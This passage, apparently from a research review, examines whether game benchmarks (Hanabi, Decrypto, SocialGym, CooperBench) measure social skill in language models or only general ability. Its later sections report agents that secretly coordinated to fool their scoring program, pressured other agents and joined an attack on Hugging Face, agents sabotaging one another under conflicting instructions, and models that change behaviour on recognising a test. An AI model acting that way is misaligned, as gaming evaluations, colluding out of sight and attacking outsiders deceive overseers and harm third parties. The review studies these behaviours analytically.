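A third possibility is that the scores reflect general ability. A model that reads instructions carefully, remembers events and calculates well may do well in many games without any specifically social skill. Testing models with new games and partners can't rule this out, because general ability would carry over too. Researchers also need evidence of discriminant validity, which means that scores correlate more strongly with tests of similar abilities than with tests of different ones.

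The main benchmarks leave room for different tricks:

| Test | Type of game | Partners | What is held out | What is scored | Best-known way to score well without the intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Purely cooperative | Copies, other agents, people | Partners, except in self-play | Cards played | Share a hat code |
| Overcooked | Purely cooperative | Copies, other agents, people | Partners, and sometimes the kitchen | Soups served | Cook quickly alone while the partner stays out of the way |
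| Melting Pot and its contest | All types; mixed-motive in the contest | Designers' bots | Bots | Focal agents' average reward | Recognise teammates and exploit everyone else |
| Concordia contest | Mixed-motive | Organisers' characters, then other entries | Characters and scenarios | Agent's own return | Tune the scaffold to the public scenarios, which helps only in development |
| Diplomacy | Mixed-motive between pairs of players | Copies, other models, people | Usually only the partners | Wins or supply centres | Plan moves so well that negotiation hardly matters |
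| Shared lake | Social dilemma | Mostly copies | Nothing | Months survived | Copy the sustainable limit when the prompt states it |
| Repeated dilemmas | Mostly social dilemmas | Other models, simple programs, people | Partner's strategy | Points or cooperation rate | Recognise the game and apply textbook advice |

Testing agents with unfamiliar partners rules out only the strategies that depend on a familiar partner. In Hanabi, a hat-guessing code fails with a partner who doesn't know the code, but the hand-written rules that won the Melting Pot contest worked on bots their developers had never seen.

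### Do the same models do well in different games?

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models in 22 games under one set of procedures. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each played only against the other models, and the rules of each game decided the outcome.

The games fall into five families, and the ranking of models depends on the family. Models ranked similarly in hidden-role games such as Werewolves, where players try to identify a secret minority, and in games about alliances and persuasion (a correlation of 0.88). Bluffing games produced a different order, with Gemma3-4B third and the much larger Gemma3-27B last. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three individual games.

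One of those three was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which a sheriff can inspect merchants' bags or accept bribes to let them pass. Qwen inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. Since 85% of those bags contained contraband, a sheriff can do well by routinely inspecting them, without understanding the merchant.

He and colleagues also compared the rankings with those from tests outside the games. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, while ToMBench and FANToM contain questions about what characters know and believe. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

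| Games | MMLU-Pro | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Payoff-table games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic games, such as bargaining | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

The hidden-role scores agree slightly better with theory-of-mind tests than with the general test. But the ten models differ so much in size that the larger ones would probably lead on almost any test. A partial correlation estimates how closely two rankings agree after allowing for a third:

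partial correlation = (*r_GT* − *r_GM* × *r_TM*) / √((1 − *r_GM*²) × (1 − *r_TM*²))

Suppose that scores on ToMBench, a theory-of-mind test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, correlate at 0.85 (an assumed figure). The partial correlation between hidden-role ranking and ToMBench, controlling for MMLU-Pro, is then 0.68, while the partial correlation between hidden-role ranking and MMLU-Pro, controlling for ToMBench, is only 0.20. On that assumption, theory-of-mind scores help predict hidden-role play even after accounting for general ability. With only ten models, though, the true value of the first partial correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

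Secret-keeping rates are somewhat better evidence of a distinct skill. In two games, the researchers counted how often models avoided revealing a secret word or place. These rates correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and another general test, GPQA.

The low correlations for economic games are harder to interpret. The economic ranking is based on only two games, and it partly reflects the scoring rule. The player with more points wins, so a model that accepts 4 of 10 tokens loses 4 to 6, even if the alternative was nothing for either player. A model can therefore improve its rank by refusing a deal that benefits both players. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers.

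### Problems with theory-of-mind questions

The outside tests also have validity problems. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) argues that much of what they reward is reading a story correctly and keeping track of what happens in it. A model can also give the correct final answer despite making a mistake. In an example from *OmniToM* (2026), a model knows where Bob thinks a ball is but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes.

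Knowing what someone believes is also different from using that knowledge. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports that models are better at stating what a person knows than at predicting or judging that person's behaviour. Similarly, GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves in the Battle of the Sexes but didn't act on the predictions. Two newer tests therefore require models to use theory of mind while playing a game.

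### Decrypto and a baseline that models nobody

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted a word game that demands little besides language and reasoning about other players. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. A turn has three steps:

1. Alice draws a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit. She might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
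2. Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, each guess the code. Bob knows the keywords, but Eve has only the hints and codes from earlier turns.
3. Everyone sees the code and both guesses.

Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice's hints must therefore be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve. Bob does best if he considers what Alice thinks Eve will understand.

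The researchers' baseline players use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Alice picks hints at random from the 16 words closest to each keyword, after removing those closer to another keyword. Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword, and Eve matches it to the digit whose earlier hints have the closest average. None of them models another player, yet the baseline Alice and Bob outperformed every team of language models tested.

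The baseline did much worse with people. The researchers recorded ten games between human pairs and a language-model Eve, then replayed them with different programs in Bob's place:

| Player in Bob's place | Games won | Average turns survived |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Word embeddings (two versions) | 0% | 2.7 and 3.1 |

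Bob's role with a human partner therefore requires something the baseline lacks, which could be either theory of mind or knowledge of culture and idiom. Eve's role is easier to play without modelling anyone. Human pairs won 20% of their games against one of the embedding programs as Eve, the same share as against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, although the two language models intercepted more codes.

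Lupu and colleagues also tested theory of mind directly by asking models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. Most models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. They made this mistake even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and 24 codes are possible. The older Llama 3.1-70B correctly answered that Eve could only guess at random.

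In another test, the researchers revealed the keywords to Eve and asked what she had thought they were beforehand. Most models answered with something other than the real keywords, which shows that they could represent a mistaken belief. But no model's answer matched its earlier guess more than 10% of the time. Failing this stricter test is weaker evidence of poor theory of mind, because each question was a separate prompt and the model could not see its earlier guess.

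Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best artificial partner for people but failed the perspective test, which required seeing the game from Eve's position. Game scores were stable across 625 versions of the prompt, which rules out a lucky prompt as the explanation. But the scores depended mainly on models' general capabilities, so they are less useful for isolating theory of mind. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better on both the game and the perspective test.

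### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) used a simpler game. Two copies of a model each choose one of four words without communicating, and they succeed if they choose the same one. Each copy has a profession, and the right choice depends on which copy knows what.

Suppose one player is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are *oven*, *spade*, *basil* and *time* (an invented example):

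| What the players know | Best choice for both | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | *basil* | It suits both of them |
| Only the chef knows the other's profession | *spade* | The gardener has no reason to think of cooking |
| Neither knows | *time* | It doesn't depend on either profession |

No fixed strategy works in all three conditions. A model can find *basil* by association alone, but association fails when only one player is informed. Most of the 14 models coordinated on the intended word in fewer than half of the games in the easiest condition, and in about 20–30% when only one player was informed. Their written reasoning often treated private information as shared.

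Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to 100% in the first two conditions with every prompt, which is good evidence that it was tracking who knew what. When neither player had information about the other, it did poorly unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. The study used only ten sets of words, and Gemini had written them, which may have helped it find the intended answers. The other 13 models were smaller or lighter, so the study doesn't show whether other leading models would do as well.

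### Does practice in one game help in another?

Training on Hanabi improved a small model's performance at a group guessing game, but better memory could explain the gain. He et al. tried a method that needs less compute, in which a model played ten games against itself, wrote a strategy guide and used the guide in later games.

A guide based on the same game raised GPT-5-mini's rating by 51 Elo points on average, enough to raise its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 57%. Most of the gain came from playing the hidden side in Werewolves, where its win rate rose from 37% to 67%. With guides based on other games, its rating fell by 13 points, which could easily be chance, and Qwen3-32B's fell by 45. The advice was mostly specific to one game, although a model might have transferable skills that it can't put into a written guide.

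Training specifically for theory of mind didn't carry over to Decrypto either. Lupu and colleagues tested ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on theory-of-mind data. It did slightly worse than the original model both as Bob and as Eve. We would expect this if the training mainly taught the model to answer a particular kind of question.

### Coding agents that have to work together

Software development offers a test outside games that controls for general ability. Researchers can give two tasks to one agent, then give the same tasks to a pair of agents. If the pair does worse, coding ability alone does not explain the failure.

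In *CooperBench*, two agents add different features to the same program. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The pair succeeds only if the two sets of changes fit together and both features pass their tests. Across 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. Messages reduced direct conflicts in the code but didn't raise the success rate. Agents ignored questions, broke promises and misunderstood what their partners were doing.

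The same pattern appears in a very different task. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models by having two copies of each agree on a route through a maze, with about half the squares hidden from each copy. Many models that solved mazes well alone did worse with a copy of themselves. Finding this problem in both coding and mazes is some evidence that working together is a distinct ability.

However, a better set-up can remove the problem without changing the model. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organising teams of agents, reports these results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of CooperBench tasks:

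| Set-up | Pairs of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 26 |
| Two agents, standard set-up | 13 |
| Two agents, Relic | 28 |

The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to matter, but the rise from 13 to 28 is large. A low score for two agents can therefore reflect how the developers organised them. CooperBench (2026) reached a related conclusion from runs with GPT-5.5, where the main difficulty was combining the code rather than writing it. Some pairs copied so much of each other's changes that both ended up with the same feature and lost the other one.

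Failures caused by missing information can also look like poor social skill. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies code changes that work separately and merge cleanly but fail in combination, because one agent relied on code that the other had since changed. To measure the effect of this outdated information, it compares these agents with ones that can see the other's finished work. *AsynCodeBench* (2026) found that conventional measures of success can also hide unresolved coordination failures.

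Stronger models seem to cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of two to four agents on planning tasks, the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady as teams grew, while that of weaker open models declined more sharply. General ability could account for this, because larger teams also give a model more to keep track of. Researchers could give the same models both the games in the table and teamwork tests, then check whether game scores predict the difference between working alone and working in pairs.

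### Agents that gave up their own tasks

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They cooperated extensively without being asked to, mainly on ways to fool the program that would score them, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

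Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing the test but would give the group useful information. Others tried to recruit agents with little budget left, sometimes pressing them to take part. METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

The sacrifices may have been smaller than they seem. An agent that has nearly exhausted its budget, or believes its attempt will be disqualified, has little to lose. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University: the agents may give in to pressure because their training made them agreeable, imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or have learned to pursue a shared reward while training with other agents.

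A researcher who had seen only simple game scores would hardly have predicted that the agents in this incident would risk their own tasks for others. In Kundu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma study, nearly all the models defected when they knew nothing about their partner. The two results don't contradict each other, because the study used different models and instructed them to maximise their own points.

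A test that counted only the group's success would also have given the incident a high score. The agents helped one another while harming an outside company and undermining the test, much as the winning Melting Pot agents helped their own side at the bots' expense.

Other agents have done the opposite. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which agents working on the same software project had incompatible instructions. All the models tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. The two cases involved different models, so they don't show how one model would behave in both situations, but they suggest that a single cooperativeness score would leave out a great deal about the situation.

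### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested can influence its cooperation rate more easily than its Hanabi score. If it can both cooperate and defect, it may choose whichever it thinks the tester wants. In Hanabi, it could deliberately play badly, but it still has to play well to get a high score.

A model that doesn't recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma in a new story may still recognise that it is being tested if the prompt has numbered rounds, points and anonymous players.

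The agents in the July incident knew that a program would score them, and they planned extensively around what they thought it would check. METR found that some of those beliefs were wrong. Knowing about a test can therefore change an agent's behaviour without improving it, because the agent has another target. In a June progress report, METR (2026) put little weight on propensity benchmarks, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

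To measure how recognizing a test affects cooperation in a social game, researchers could keep the payoffs and partners the same and vary only the signs that it is a test. For example, they could present the same choice once as a numbered game and once as part of an ordinary office task. A change in the cooperation rate would show that the setting matters, but not that recognition is the cause, since the new wording might also change which behavior the model treats as appropriate. Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test would help only if it answered truthfully.

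### The case for each side

The best argument that the scores reflect a general skill is that the same demand recurs across tests. A Hanabi player has to ask why a partner gave a hint, Bob has to ask why Alice chose a word, and the chef has to consider what the gardener doesn't know. GPT-4 coordinated better in the Battle of the Sexes when prompted to predict its partner's move first. Secret-keeping rates agree more closely with scores on theory-of-mind tests than with scores on general ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved two versions of the word game that require opposite choices from an informed player, which would be difficult with a single trick. On this view, the tricks expose flaws in individual benchmarks, but a varied set of tests would still reveal the underlying skill.

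The opposing argument is that researchers or contestants have found an unintended explanation for success or failure in every main benchmark. Hat codes produce near-perfect Hanabi teams. In Overcooked, practice with unfamiliar states removed much of what had looked like a failure to coordinate. Hand-written rules won the Melting Pot contest, entrants' Concordia scores fell in the hidden scenarios, and Cicero won at Diplomacy mainly through planning. Rewording a simple dilemma can reverse a model's choices. Combining flawed tests helps only if their flaws differ, but most of these tests reward good reading, memory and calculation.

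The evidence so far favours the second argument. Several games call for partner modelling, but they may not all draw on the same ability, and winners may not model their partners at all. In Decrypto, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best AI partner for people, yet it predicted that an eavesdropper with no information would guess the code.
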